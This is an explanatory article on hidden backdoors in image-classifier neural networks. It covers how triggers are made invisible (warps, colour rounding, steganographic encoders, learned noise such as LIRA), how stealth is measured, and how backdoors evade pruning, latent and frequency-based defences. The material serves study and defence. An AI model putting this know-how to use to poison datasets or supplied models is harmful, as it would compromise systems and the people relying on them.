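# Imperceptible and latent-space backdoor attacks on neural networks: how the trigger is hidden and why the backdoor survives common defences

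## Backdoors, triggers and what it means to hide them

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a neural network give an answer chosen by an attacker whenever a particular signal, the trigger, appears in the input. On all other inputs the network works normally, so an owner who only measures accuracy on ordinary test data will not notice the backdoor. Most research on backdoors concerns image classifiers, and the early triggers were easy to see, such as a sticker on a road sign. Researchers have since built triggers that people cannot see, backdoors whose triggered inputs produce activations inside the network similar to those of ordinary inputs, and backdoors that leave little trace in the network's weights. An attack can succeed at one of these kinds of hiding and fail badly at another.

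An image classifier takes in an image as a long list of pixel values and returns a probability for each class it covers. Between the image and the answer sit the hidden layers. Each one multiplies the numbers from the layer before it by a table of weights, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function:

$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

Here $a_0$ is the image, and the numbers in $a_i$ are the activations of layer $i$. An input's latent representation is the vector of activations it produces in a hidden layer. This research usually uses convolutional networks, in which the neurons of a layer form channels. All neurons in a channel apply the same small filter to different parts of the image.

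The last hidden layer is called the penultimate layer. A linear output layer takes its activations $a_L$ and computes a score $w_c \cdot a_L + b_c$ for each class $c$, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. (A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order.) Because the scores are linear, each class occupies a region of latent space with flat boundaries, and two inputs in the same region can be far apart.

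Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss, which measures how far its answers are from the correct labels, summed over all the training examples.

### Planting a backdoor

The standard demonstration is *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which planted a backdoor in a road-sign detector. The dataset had 8,612 images of American signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. The team copied stop-sign images, pasted a picture about the size of a Post-it note onto the bottom of each sign, labelled the copies as speed-limit signs, and trained the network on the originals and altered copies together. With a yellow square, a bomb and a flower as triggers, the networks classified 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs, respectively. Their average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained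 without the backdoor. The team also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

The average accuracies make the attack look slightly harder to notice than it was. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9% when the trigger was the yellow square and to 76.3% when it was the bomb, so a buyer who checked each class separately might have become suspicious.

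Why does ordinary training produce such a rule? Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, write the training objective as a sum over clean examples plus a sum over triggered ones. With $T$ for the operation that adds the trigger and $\eta(y)$ for the label the attacker wants, it is

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} L(f_\theta(x_i), y_i) + \sum_{j=1}^{m} L(f_\theta(T(x_j)), \eta(y_j))$$

This expression treats poisoned and clean examples the same way, so the weights $\theta$ that do best on the whole sum make the network classify clean images correctly and output the attacker's label when the trigger appears.

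The user generally fixes the network's architecture, so an attacker can't add a second network to detect the trigger and override the normal output. Instead, the trigger detector has to share the classifier's weights. In one of their road-sign networks, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active only when the trigger was in the image. A defender can look for neurons like these in both the activations and the weights.

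In a backdoor attack, the attacker chooses a trigger and makes the model respond to it. An adversarial example, by contrast, is a small change to an input that fools an honestly trained model, so the attacker has to find a weakness that already exists.

### Two conditions, and how to score them

Doan, Lao and colleagues (2021), in *LIRA*, state what the attacker wants as two conditions on the model $f$, for every clean input $x$ with true class $y$:

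$$f(x) = y, \qquad f(T(x)) = \eta(y)$$

In the all-to-one setting, $\eta(y) = c$, so every triggered input goes to a single target class. In the all-to-all setting, $\eta(y) = (y+1) \bmod |C|$, where $|C|$ is the number of classes, so the target is the class after the true one. The stop-sign attack is narrower than both because it redirects only one source class. Gu and colleagues also tried the all-to-all attack on handwritten digits, using a mark in the corner of the image to make the network classify each digit as the next one. The network failed to output the attacker's label for only 0.56% of triggered digits, and its error on clean digits was 0.48%, slightly below the 0.50% of a network trained without the backdoor.

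All-to-all gets much harder as the number of classes grows. LIRA, an attack that trains a trigger generator alongside the classifier, succeeded on 100% of triggered images in the all-to-one setting on Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class set of small photographs. In the all-to-all setting it succeeded on 59%, and the model's clean accuracy was 58%. These two numbers are probably close because the model must in effect work out $y$ before it can answer with the class after $y$, so it can hardly output the attacker's label much more often than it classifies correctly.

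Researchers report how closely a model meets the two conditions. Suppose a test set has 1,000 images, 100 from each of ten classes. If the model labels 940 of them correctly, its clean accuracy is 94%. To measure the attack success rate, researchers exclude the 100 images that already belong to the target class and add the trigger to the other 900. If the model assigns 882 of these to the target class, the attack success rate is 98%.

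Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, define the rate over the whole test distribution, which includes those 100. A perfectly accurate model with no backdoor would then score 10% here by classifying the target class correctly. Clean accuracy also needs a reference point, so Abad and colleagues report the drop from a clean model's accuracy.

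### Two kinds of attacker

In data poisoning, the attacker can change only the training data. Abad and colleagues assume an attacker who can alter the images and labels in a small part of the training set but knows neither the victim's network nor the training algorithm. This scenario is realistic because large image collections come from crowds of untrusted contributors. The altered share of the training set is called the poisoning rate. A more constrained attacker changes only the images and leaves the labels correct (a clean-label attack), so someone checking labels against pictures finds no mismatch.

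Other attackers control the training or the weights and deliver the finished model, which is a supply-chain attack. Gu and colleagues consider a user who sends a network design and training data to an outside firm, gets weights back, and accepts them if accuracy on a private validation set is high enough. The firm may change the training procedure in any way or set weights by hand. In their experiments, Gu and colleagues only added training images and, for some of the digit attacks, adjusted settings such as the step size to get training to converge.

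Later attacks need control over training. LIRA repeatedly computes how a change in the trigger would change the output of a classifier that is still being trained. Attacks that make triggered inputs resemble clean ones in latent space typically add a term to the training objective that compares their latent representations. An attacker who can only add images to a dataset cannot directly do either.

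Poisoning attacks can partly get around this. Adap-Patch, for example, includes some triggered training images with their correct labels, which weakens the link between trigger and target class and makes the latent traces fainter. But most learned triggers and most latent-space attacks assume a supply-chain attacker, so their results are little evidence of what an attacker who can only contribute data could do.

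### Three senses of stealth

Input stealth means that $T(x)$ looks like $x$. This is usually formalised as a perturbation budget, which allows no pixel value to change by more than $\varepsilon$, or $\|T(x) - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$. Other measures of change can rank attacks differently. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) compared a BadNets patch with WaNet, whose trigger is a slight warping of the whole image. On small photographs, the patch changed some pixel values by 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, while WaNet changed them by at most 0.17. But the total change over all pixels was smaller for the patch, at 13 against 47 for WaNet.

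Latent stealth means that triggered inputs lie among clean inputs of the target class in a hidden layer, usually the penultimate one. Many defenders assume instead that the two form distinguishable groups, which is called the assumption of latent separability. An invisible trigger does not by itself break this assumption, because training only requires triggered inputs to fall somewhere in the target class's region, and that region has plenty of room away from the clean ones. In *Backdoor Attack with Imperceptible Input and Latent Modification*, Doan, Lao and Li trained backdoors with imperceptible noise as the trigger but left out the part of their method that matches latent representations. Triggered and clean images with the same predicted class then formed clearly separate clusters.

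Parameter stealth means that no small, identifiable set of neurons, channels or weights carries the backdoor. One way to test for it is to add the trigger to a batch of images and measure how much each channel's activations change. This test requires already having the trigger, so it is useful for research but not as a defence. Parameter stealth is distinct from latent stealth because two models can produce similarly distributed latent representations through quite different internal computations.

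Tajalli and colleagues' measurements on CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of small photographs, show how far the three can diverge. In the table below, the silhouette score measures how clearly triggered examples separate from clean ones in a simplified map of the penultimate layer. A score of 1 means tight, separate clusters, and a score near 0 means overlap. The last column gives the strongest response to the trigger by any channel in the final convolutional layer.

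| Attack (poisoning rate) | Attack success rate | Largest pixel change | Silhouette score | Strongest channel reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch (0.3%) | 100% | 0.81 | 0.36 | 8.0 |
| WaNet (2%) | 95.3% | 0.17 | 0.38 | 14.3 |
| Adap-Patch (0.3%) | 92.2% | 0.91 | 0.05 | 3.9 |
| DFBA (no poisoned data) | 100% | 0.84 | not defined | 413 |

WaNet's trigger changes individual pixels by far the least, yet its triggered images cluster about as distinctly as those with the crude patch, and one of its channels reacts more strongly. Adap-Patch uses a plainly visible patch but hides well in latent space. DFBA is a supply-chain attack that writes the backdoor directly into the weights, using one channel in each layer, and that channel stands out by a very large margin.

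These differences affect how well a backdoor survives defences. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, applied four pruning methods, which remove suspicious neurons, to backdoored CIFAR-10 models. All four cut WaNet's attack success rate from 99% to below 5%. The visible BadNets patch held up better, with one method leaving it at 72% and another at 49%. They conjecture that a faint trigger has to rely on more influential internal features to work. That may be right, but the pattern is not uniform. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, the method that had left the patch at 49% on CIFAR-10 left WaNet at 99.8% and the patch at 65%.

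Tajalli and colleagues compared ten attacks across four datasets and found that none left the smallest trace in the input, the latent space and the parameters at once. BppAttack, which slightly coarsens an image's colours, left the smallest trace in the input. Adap-Patch left the smallest in latent space, and Grond, which repeatedly resets suspicious channels during training, left the smallest in the parameters. They also computed rank correlations between the measures, where +1 would mean that two measures put the attacks in the same order. Input and parameter measures correlated at −0.28 on average, input and latent measures at −0.09, and latent and parameter measures at +0.42. These correlations are modest and come from ten attacks, mostly designed with one kind of stealth in mind. They are good evidence against inferring one kind of stealth from another, but much weaker evidence that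 a future attack could not have all three.

A small trace in latent space can also mean that the model never learned the backdoor. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, BppAttack at a poisoning rate of 0.3% left almost no latent gap between triggered and clean images, but its attack success rate was 1%. At 5% poisoning, the success rate rose to 74% and the latent distance grew from 0.04 to 1.34. Any measure of stealth therefore needs to be reported with the attack success rate.

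### Where defenders look

Defences fall into four broad families. Trigger search looks for a pattern that would send inputs from many classes into one class, and treats an unusually small pattern as a sign of a backdoor. Run-time inspection examines each input as it arrives, for instance by disturbing the image and checking whether the prediction is suspiciously stable. Latent inspection compares the hidden-layer activations of inputs that the model puts in the same class and looks for a distinct group. Weight repair tries to remove the backdoor without identifying the trigger, by pruning neurons or fine-tuning the model, usually with a small set of clean images.

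## Triggers that people cannot see

A person inspecting a training set, or the images reaching a deployed model, would notice a yellow square on many of the stop signs. Much of the research after BadNets was on triggers designed to pass this kind of inspection. Whether they do depends on what "cannot see" means, and the usual measures of visibility give results that conflict with each other and sometimes with human judgment.

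### Measuring how visible a change is

The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the simplest measure. An ordinary image file stores each colour value of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers call these steps grey levels. Papers often rescale them to run from 0 to 1. LIRA, the attack that learns its trigger alongside the classifier, uses $\varepsilon = 0.005$ on that scale, which converts to

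$$0.005 \times 255 = 1.275 \text{ grey levels}$$

A saved image stores pixel values as whole numbers, so this means each value changes by one level or not at all, and rounding can erase part of the trigger. Doan and colleagues report that people typically see no difference when the change is below 0.01, or 2.55 levels, even in plain images of handwritten digits.

A budget limits the worst pixel but ignores how many pixels change. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) averages over the whole image instead. With MSE for the mean of the squared pixel changes,

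$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

in decibels, and a higher value means a smaller change. Any trigger within LIRA's budget scores at least 46 dB.

Two other measures try to come closer to human vision. The structural similarity index (SSIM) slides a small window over both images and compares brightness, contrast and pattern at each position:

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2)}$$

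Here $\mu$ is the mean pixel value in the window, $\sigma^2$ is the variance, and $\sigma_{xy}$ is the covariance between the two images. The constants $C$ keep the fraction stable when the window is nearly uniform. Identical images score 1. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) runs both images through a trained recognition network and adds up the differences between their hidden-layer activations, with weights fitted to people's judgements of which images look alike. A lower LPIPS means a closer match.

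A small warp can change pixel values a lot and still be hard to see. For example, a row of pixels that crosses the edge of a sign might have values 40, 40, 200, 200. Shifting the edge by a quarter of a pixel turns the first 200 into 160. This change of 40 levels is about thirty times the maximum LIRA allows, but the viewer sees the same edge in nearly the same place. Random noise of up to 40 levels has the same maximum change but looks like heavy speckle. A tight limit on pixel change would rule out both, although people would notice only the noise.

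PSNR can also be misleading in the other direction. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) compared their own trigger, which hides a string of text in the image as noise, with a square blended into the corner at 10% strength. The square had a PSNR of 45.8 dB and a maximum change of 23 levels, while their own trigger scored far worse on both measures, at 27.2 dB and 83 levels. Yet they describe the square as "quite obvious", especially on dark backgrounds, and their own images as natural-looking.

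They were judging a rival attack, so their claim deserves some skepticism, but the arithmetic makes its first half believable. PSNR averages the error over the whole image, and the square covers only 400 of about 50,000 pixels. Changing every pixel by about 1.3 levels would also give a PSNR of 45.8 dB, and that is nearly LIRA's worst case. A faint but visible square in the corner can therefore get almost the same PSNR as invisible noise.

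### Adding a pattern: blends, stripes and reflections

Many attackers fix the trigger by a rule before they train anything. In an early example, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, mixed each image $x$ with a pattern $k$:

$$T(x) = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$$

Blending a trigger image into a photograph produces a faint double exposure. At a blend ratio of $\alpha = 0.1$, no pixel can change by more than 25.5 levels on the 0–255 scale. "Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning" tested a Hello Kitty cartoon and a field of random pixels as triggers, and judged that the random field could be blended at a higher $\alpha$ before anyone noticed. The cartoon is probably easier to notice because the eye picks out its outlines. Adding 115 blended images to a training set of about 600,000 face photographs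 was enough for an attack success rate above 80%.

They also let $\alpha$ differ between training and use. In one experiment they blended a pair of purple sunglasses into 57 training images at $\alpha = 0.2$, then attacked with the glasses fully opaque and succeeded more than 90% of the time. The trigger was faint only in the training images. During the attack, someone watching the camera would have seen a person in purple sunglasses, which is unusual but unlikely to cause alarm.

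Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, added a sine wave across the columns of the image:

$$v(i,j) = \Delta \sin(2\pi j f/m)$$

where $j$ is the column and $m$ the number of columns. For traffic signs they chose $\Delta = 20$ and $f = 6$, which gives six soft vertical stripes, each at most 20 levels brighter or darker than the original. They call the result almost, though not perfectly, invisible. Regular stripes stand out on smooth surfaces, and a single sine wave also leaves a spike at one known frequency in every triggered image, which should make it an easy target for a statistical test. For handwritten digits they used a slow brightening from left to right, which is harder to notice against a dark background.

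Reflections take a different approach, because the viewer may well see them and think nothing of it. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Reflection Backdoor*, imitated photographs taken through glass by adding a second image $x_R$, filtered by a kernel $k$:

$$T(x) = x + x_R \otimes k$$

The kernel dims an in-focus reflection, blurs an out-of-focus one, or produces two shifted copies, as thick glass does. A random mixture of the three had a PSNR of 25.0 dB and an SSIM of 0.83, so these triggers are not hidden by the usual measures and depend on the viewer not expecting an attack.

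### Moving, encoding and rounding pixels

In *WaNet*, Nguyen and Tran (2021) use a trigger that slightly moves existing pixels, because people readily spot added content but are bad at noticing small geometric distortions. They lay a coarse $k \times k$ grid over the image and give each grid point a random offset. They then rescale the offsets so that their average size equals a strength $s$, interpolate smoothly between the grid points to get an offset for every pixel, and clip any offset that would reach beyond the border. They apply the same warping field $M$ to every image, but the resulting changes in pixel values depend on the image. They found the effect almost invisible for $k < 6$ and $s < 0.75$, and used $k = 4$ and $s = 0.5$.

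Training on warped images in the ordinary way produced a backdoor that worked, but for the wrong reason. The network had learned pixel-level artefacts of the warping process instead of the particular warp, and a trigger-search defence then found a small pattern of scattered dots that set off the backdoor. Nguyen and Tran's remedy, which they call noise mode, adds images with a perturbed warp and the correct label:

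$$(x,y) \mapsto \begin{cases} (x,\,y) & \text{with probability } 0.7\\ (W(x, M),\,c) & \text{with probability } 0.1\\ (W(x, M+\text{random}),\,y) & \text{with probability } 0.2\end{cases}$$

$W$ applies the warp and $c$ is the target class. Traces common to all warped images no longer predict the target class, so the network has to learn to recognise $M$ specifically. On CIFAR-10, the finished model put 99.6% of triggered images in the target class. It correctly classified 94.2% of clean images and 93.6% of randomly warped ones. The trigger also worked after being photographed, with the attack succeeding on 96% of 50 triggered images captured from a screen with a phone.

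Viewers noticed some of the warps, most often when a round sign was not quite round or a straight edge bent slightly. A statistical test may also be able to detect the warping, because it leaves pixel-level artefacts that the network picked up when trained without noise mode. Noise mode stops the classifier from relying on these artefacts but does not remove them from the image.

Steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside an ordinary-looking file, is another way to hide a trigger. An early version, described in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019), writes text directly into the image. Shorter text is harder to see but also harder for the network to learn.

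Li and colleagues instead trained two networks together. An encoder takes an image and a short string and returns an image that looks almost the same, and a decoder tries to recover the string. The training objective penalises visible differences, measured partly by LPIPS, and errors in the recovered string. The attacker then runs the encoder on some training images and gives them the target label. With 10% of the training set altered, the attack succeeded on 99.5% of triggered images from a 200-class subset of ImageNet. The attacker needs no control over the victim's training. An encoder trained on faces worked about as well on ImageNet as one trained on ImageNet. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025) follows the same encoder-decoder design.

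The noise differs from image to image, which makes it a sample-specific trigger. Li and colleagues tested how much that matters by adding the noise computed for one image to another. The attack's success rate fell to 23.3% on ImageNet but stayed at 98.1% on a set of celebrity faces. So the network evidently responds to something that the noise patterns for different faces have in common, and a defender might look for it. Li and colleagues suggest that faces are so alike that a trigger made for one also works on another.

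Wang, Zhai and Ma (2022), in *BppAttack*, reject pixel distances and SSIM as poor matches for human vision, and start from the finding that people barely notice small reductions in colour depth. Their trigger rounds each colour value from $m$ bits to $d$ bits. With $N = 2^m - 1$ and $n = 2^d - 1$ for the largest whole numbers that $m$ and $d$ bits can hold, it is

$$T(x) = \frac{N}{n}\,\text{round}\left(\frac{n\,x}{N}\right)$$

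With $m = 8$ and the default $d = 5$, each channel keeps 32 of its 256 possible values, and rounding moves a value by at most about 4 levels. This can produce visible bands in smooth areas such as a sky. Wang and colleagues therefore add dithering, which passes each pixel's rounding error on to its neighbours to preserve the local average colour. Dithering breaks up the bands, though it can double the largest change. At $d = 7$, the change became so small that the network had trouble learning it and the success rate dropped.

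This trigger is about as hard for a viewer to notice as any, but a program could easily detect it. A triggered image contains at most 32 distinct, evenly spaced values per channel, which a few lines of code could count. Wang and colleagues themselves name colour-depth checking as a likely defence.

### Triggers and traces in frequency space

An image can also be written as a sum of waves, from broad ones that carry gradual changes in brightness to fine ones that carry sharp detail. The discrete cosine transform computes the strength of each wave. An attacker can change a few of these strengths and convert back, which spreads a faint ripple over the whole image. The stripes of Barni and colleagues are essentially the simplest case. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in the Frequency Domain* (2022) describes a more careful method, which picks frequencies that hold up well against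 filtering, then keeps each change too small for people to notice. If every triggered image is changed at the same frequencies, though, averaging the spectra of many such images should reveal the changes.

Defenders can apply the same transform to triggers that were not designed with frequencies in mind. Neighbouring pixels in natural photographs tend to be similar, so low frequencies dominate and strength falls roughly with the square of the frequency. In *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) examined eight triggers, including patches, blends, watermarks and two kinds of noise meant to be invisible, and found that all of them had more high-frequency detail than natural photographs do. Patches have sharp edges, blending two unrelated pictures makes neighbouring pixels less alike, and invisible noise is itself mostly fine detail.

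They then trained a detector to distinguish the frequency spectra of clean images from those of images altered with random blocks, noise, shadows or blends, without showing it any real trigger. It caught 98.5% of triggered images on average. On CIFAR-10, it caught 90.5% of BadNets patches, while the same approach applied to raw pixels caught 1.4%.

The false-alarm rates are less impressive, at about 2% on CIFAR-10 and 12% on traffic signs. These rates can be calculated from the overall accuracy because half of the test images were clean. A detector trained on CIFAR-10 and applied to traffic signs still caught nearly every triggered image, but it also flagged about 63% of the clean ones. Adjusting it with 100 clean traffic-sign images reduced false alarms to about 17%, but it also reduced detection of blended triggers from 96% to 46%. If only one image in a thousand carries a trigger, even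 the 2% rate would produce about twenty false alarms for each triggered image caught.

Zeng and colleagues also showed that an attacker can avoid the excess detail. They repeatedly adjusted a pattern so that an ordinary classifier would misread images containing it, and filtered out the fine waves at every step. The resulting smooth pattern succeeded on 97% of CIFAR-10 images when used as the trigger in a normal poisoning attack, while random patches and photographs put through the same filter averaged 76%. After further training on this smooth trigger, the detector recognised it with 82% accuracy, so a defender who expects smooth triggers can regain some of the lost accuracy.

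Their tests did not include sine stripes, WaNet, LIRA or Li and colleagues' encoder, so the 98.5% is weak evidence about the triggers that are hardest to see. Warping averages neighbouring pixels, so it should if anything remove fine detail, while BppAttack's dithering should add some. Both predictions are guesses based on how the triggers work.

### Asking people

The most direct test of whether people can see a trigger is to show them the images. Nguyen and Tran made a triggered copy of each of 25 traffic-sign images, explained to 40 people how the attack worked, and asked them whether each of the 50 images was genuine. The fooling rate is the share of wrong answers among the 2,000 collected for each attack. Doan and colleagues repeated the procedure for LIRA and reported fooling rates of 7.4% for patches, 28.0% for WaNet and 50.4% for LIRA.

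Half of the images carried a trigger, so guessing produces an average error rate of 50%. If people see no difference and call a share $p$ of all images genuine, they are wrong on $p$ of the triggered images and $1-p$ of the clean ones, which averages to one half whatever $p$ is. Separate error rates for triggered and clean images show this pattern better than the overall rate does. In the table, the LIRA row comes from Doan and colleagues, the BppAttack row from Wang and colleagues, who used the same procedure, and the others from Nguyen and Tran.

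| Trigger | Triggered images judged genuine | Clean images judged genuine | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine stripes | 2.7% | 97.4% | 2.6% |
| Patch | 8.7% | 93.9% | 7.4% |
| Reflection | 2.3% | 86.9% | 7.7% |
| WaNet | 38.6% | 82.6% | 28.0% |
| BppAttack | 50.7% | 51.9% | 49.4% |
| LIRA | 60.8% | 60.0% | 50.4% |

People shown LIRA's images said "genuine" about 60% of the time whether or not there was a trigger. People shown WaNet's images said "genuine" for 82.6% of the clean ones and 38.6% of the triggered ones, so they were often wrong but did much better than guessing. Nguyen and Tran write that the 38.6% is not far from the 50% of random selection, but that comparison leaves out the clean images.

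The table also gives a second case where pixel distance doesn't match what people notice. WaNet's maximum change of 0.17 on CIFAR-10 is about 43 grey levels, about twice the 20 levels of Barni and colleagues' stripes. Yet viewers caught nearly all the stripes and missed well over a third of the warps. The comparison is rough because the pixel measurements and the viewing test used different images.

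The margin of error for the LIRA result is somewhere between about 2 and 14 percentage points. It would be about 2 points if all 2,000 answers were independent, but they are not, because the same 40 people judged the same 50 images. If one image tends to fool everybody and another nobody, the effective sample is closer to 50 and the margin closer to 14 points.

A more serious problem is that Doan and colleagues' figures for patches and WaNet match Nguyen and Tran's exactly. They apparently reused those figures and showed their own participants only LIRA's images. If so, the test doesn't show that those 40 people would have caught an easy trigger, and people who click without looking would also score 50%. The evidence for BppAttack is better because Wang and colleagues retested the older attacks, getting 5.0% for patches and 30.9% for WaNet. Their participants caught nearly every patch, so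 they were presumably paying attention.

LIRA's result is plausible anyway, since few people could see a difference of one grey level. It remains unclear whether people would notice any of these triggers in large photographs or faces, or if they could zoom in and raise the contrast. Doan and colleagues had to amplify LIRA's noise 500 times to show it in print, but anyone who has the original image can easily do the same after subtracting it from the altered one.

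### When the label must also look right

Most poisoning attacks, including BadNets, mislabel the images that contain the trigger. A reviewer can therefore notice a poisoned image, such as a dog labelled as a teapot, even when the trigger is invisible.

Li and colleagues' ImageNet experiment is an extreme example. The training set had 500 images in each of 200 classes, and the attack moved 10,000 altered images into one of them. That class grew to about twenty times its original size, and roughly 95% of its images were mislabelled. Counting the images in each class would have exposed the attack. Even at a 2% poisoning rate, where the attack still succeeded more than 95% of the time, the class would have been about five times its original size.

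Clean-label poisoning leaves every training label correct. Barni and colleagues define it as replacing some training examples $(x, t)$ of the target class $t$ with $(x + v, t)$, where $v$ is the trigger. At test time the attacker adds $v$ to an image of any other class, hoping the network will classify it as $t$.

Poisoning is harder for the attacker when the labels are correct. With mislabelled images, only the trigger explains the labels, so training pushes the network to use it. But the network can classify a correctly labelled 3 by its shape and has little need for the trigger. The attacker must therefore alter a large part of the target class. If the whole class is altered, the network may come to depend on the trigger and fail on clean images. With 4 as the target digit, altering 20% of the class gave a success rate of 23%, and altering 30% gave 67%. Barni and colleagues contrast such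 shares with the 1–4% that mislabelled poisoning needs. With ten classes of similar size, though, 30% of one class is only about 3% of the whole training set, so the requirement is a serious obstacle mainly for an attacker with limited access to that class.

The choice of trigger matters more when the attacker leaves the labels unchanged. Liu and colleagues altered 20% of the target-class images in a traffic-sign dataset without changing their labels. The attack succeeded 24% of the time with a BadNets patch, 73% with sine stripes and 92% with reflections. Informed viewers in Nguyen and Tran's test recognised both the stripes and the reflections almost every time.

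The triggers in WaNet, BppAttack and LIRA are much harder to see, but the standard versions of these attacks mislabel every triggered training image. All three are designed for a supply-chain attack, in which the victim never gets to inspect the labels.

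## Triggers learned together with the model

Nguyen and Tran chose their warp before training a classifier to respond to it, and Wang and colleagues did the same with their rounding rule. An attacker who controls training can instead adjust the trigger and the classifier together, so that the classifier responds to a pattern too faint for people to see. LIRA is the standard example of such a learned trigger, and *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) still lists it as the representative one.

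Learning the trigger also makes it harder to tell a backdoor from an adversarial example, which fools a model nobody has tampered with. In both cases, a network can compute invisible noise that pushes an image into a chosen class, so a high attack success rate doesn't show which kind of attack it is.

### What LIRA optimises

LIRA's trigger is noise that a second neural network, the generator $g$, computes from the image. With $\xi$ for the generator's weights,

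$$T_\xi(x) = x + g_\xi(x), \qquad \|g_\xi(x)\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The generator for handwritten digits is a small autoencoder, which compresses an image and expands the result back to full size. The generator for the other datasets is a U-Net, a larger network that also passes fine detail directly from its input side to its output side. Doan and colleagues found little difference in performance between the two.

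They state the attacker's problem at two levels, one for the classifier's weights $\theta$ and one for the generator's:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[\alpha\, L\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big) + \beta\, L\big(f_\theta(T_{\xi^*(\theta)}(x_i)), \eta(y_i)\big)\Big]$$

$$\text{where}\quad \xi^*(\theta) = \arg\min_\xi \sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f_\theta(T_\xi(x_i)), \eta(y_i)\big) \quad\text{within the budget } \varepsilon$$

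As in the objective behind BadNets, the first term covers clean images and the second covers triggered ones, but here the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between them. The trigger is also no longer fixed. The second line defines it as the best trigger within the budget for the current classifier. It is written as $\xi^*(\theta)$, a function of $\theta$, because changing the classifier also changes which trigger is best.

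The two-level form makes the problem look more adversarial than it is. Write $C(\theta)$ for the total loss on clean images and $B(\theta,\xi)$ for the total loss on triggered ones. The generator minimises the same $B$ that appears in the classifier's objective, so

$$\min_\theta \Big[\alpha\, C(\theta) + \beta \min_\xi B(\theta,\xi)\Big] = \min_{\theta,\,\xi} \Big[\alpha\, C(\theta) + \beta\, B(\theta,\xi)\Big]$$

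and the attacker is minimising a single quantity over both sets of weights. Doan and colleagues compare the setup to a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces fake images and another tries to tell them from real ones. In that setup one network's gain is the other's loss. In LIRA both networks benefit when $B$ falls, and the conflict is inside the classifier, whose weights have to serve clean and triggered images at once.

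### Why training takes two stages

Doan and colleagues give two reasons why alternating between one update to the classifier and one to the generator is unstable. First, each change to the generator produces new triggered images, so the classifier's boundaries between classes have to shift to accommodate them, which can undo progress on clean images. Second, the two networks can learn at very different speeds. If the loss on triggered images drops to almost nothing early on, the classifier may then improve only slowly on clean ones.

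Stage I therefore uses two copies of the generator. A frozen copy makes the triggered images on which the classifier trains, while a working copy is updated separately. Each step makes a trial update to the classifier using the working copy's images, then adjusts the working copy so that its triggers work on that trial classifier. After $k$ steps, the working copy replaces the frozen one. The classifier thus has a stable trigger to learn for $k$ steps at a time, and the working copy is always adjusted for a classifier that has already begun to adapt to it.

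This was enough for handwritten digits, but on the other three datasets the classifier was less accurate on clean images than an ordinary model. Doan and colleagues point out that even an ordinary classifier needs several hundred epochs (passes through the training data) to learn those datasets, but only two or three for the digits. In Stage II they freeze the generator and continue training only the classifier, on both clean and triggered images.

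LIRA's second stage is much longer than its first. Doan, Lao and colleagues, in *Supplementary Materials for LIRA*, list a $k$ of one epoch, 50 rounds of Stage I and 1,000 epochs in total. The classifier therefore sees at most 50 versions of the trigger and spends 95% of its training on the last one. For most of its training, LIRA is ordinary backdoor training in which a fixed neural network generates the triggers.

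### How well it works

Doan and colleagues tested LIRA on handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and Tiny ImageNet. They used $\varepsilon = 0.005$ and $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$ throughout. Unequal weights changed which of the two losses fell first but had little effect on the final result. The table gives WaNet's figure first and LIRA's second, and the clean accuracies come from the all-to-one models.

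| Dataset | Classes | Clean accuracy | All-to-one success | All-to-all success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 99% / 99% | 99% / 100% | 95% / 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94% / 94% | 99% / 100% | 93% / 94% |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 99% / 99% | 98% / 100% | 98% / 100% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 57% / 58% | 99% / 100% | 58% / 59% |

In the all-to-one setting, LIRA gained one or two points over WaNet, which had left almost no room for improvement. It matters more that LIRA did this with a much less visible trigger. The models also passed the detector tests that Doan and colleagues tried.

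LIRA's all-to-all success is within about a percentage point of its clean accuracy on every dataset. Its 59% success on Tiny ImageNet therefore probably reflects how hard that dataset is to classify, and a better trigger would not help much.

### Earlier generators and input-aware triggers

In *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019), Pang, Ji and colleagues alternated between improving a perturbed input and improving the model that misclassifies it, and they applied the idea to backdoors. Doan and colleagues later described LIRA as the first work to learn both the trigger function and the poisoned classifier, which is too broad a claim given the 2019 paper.

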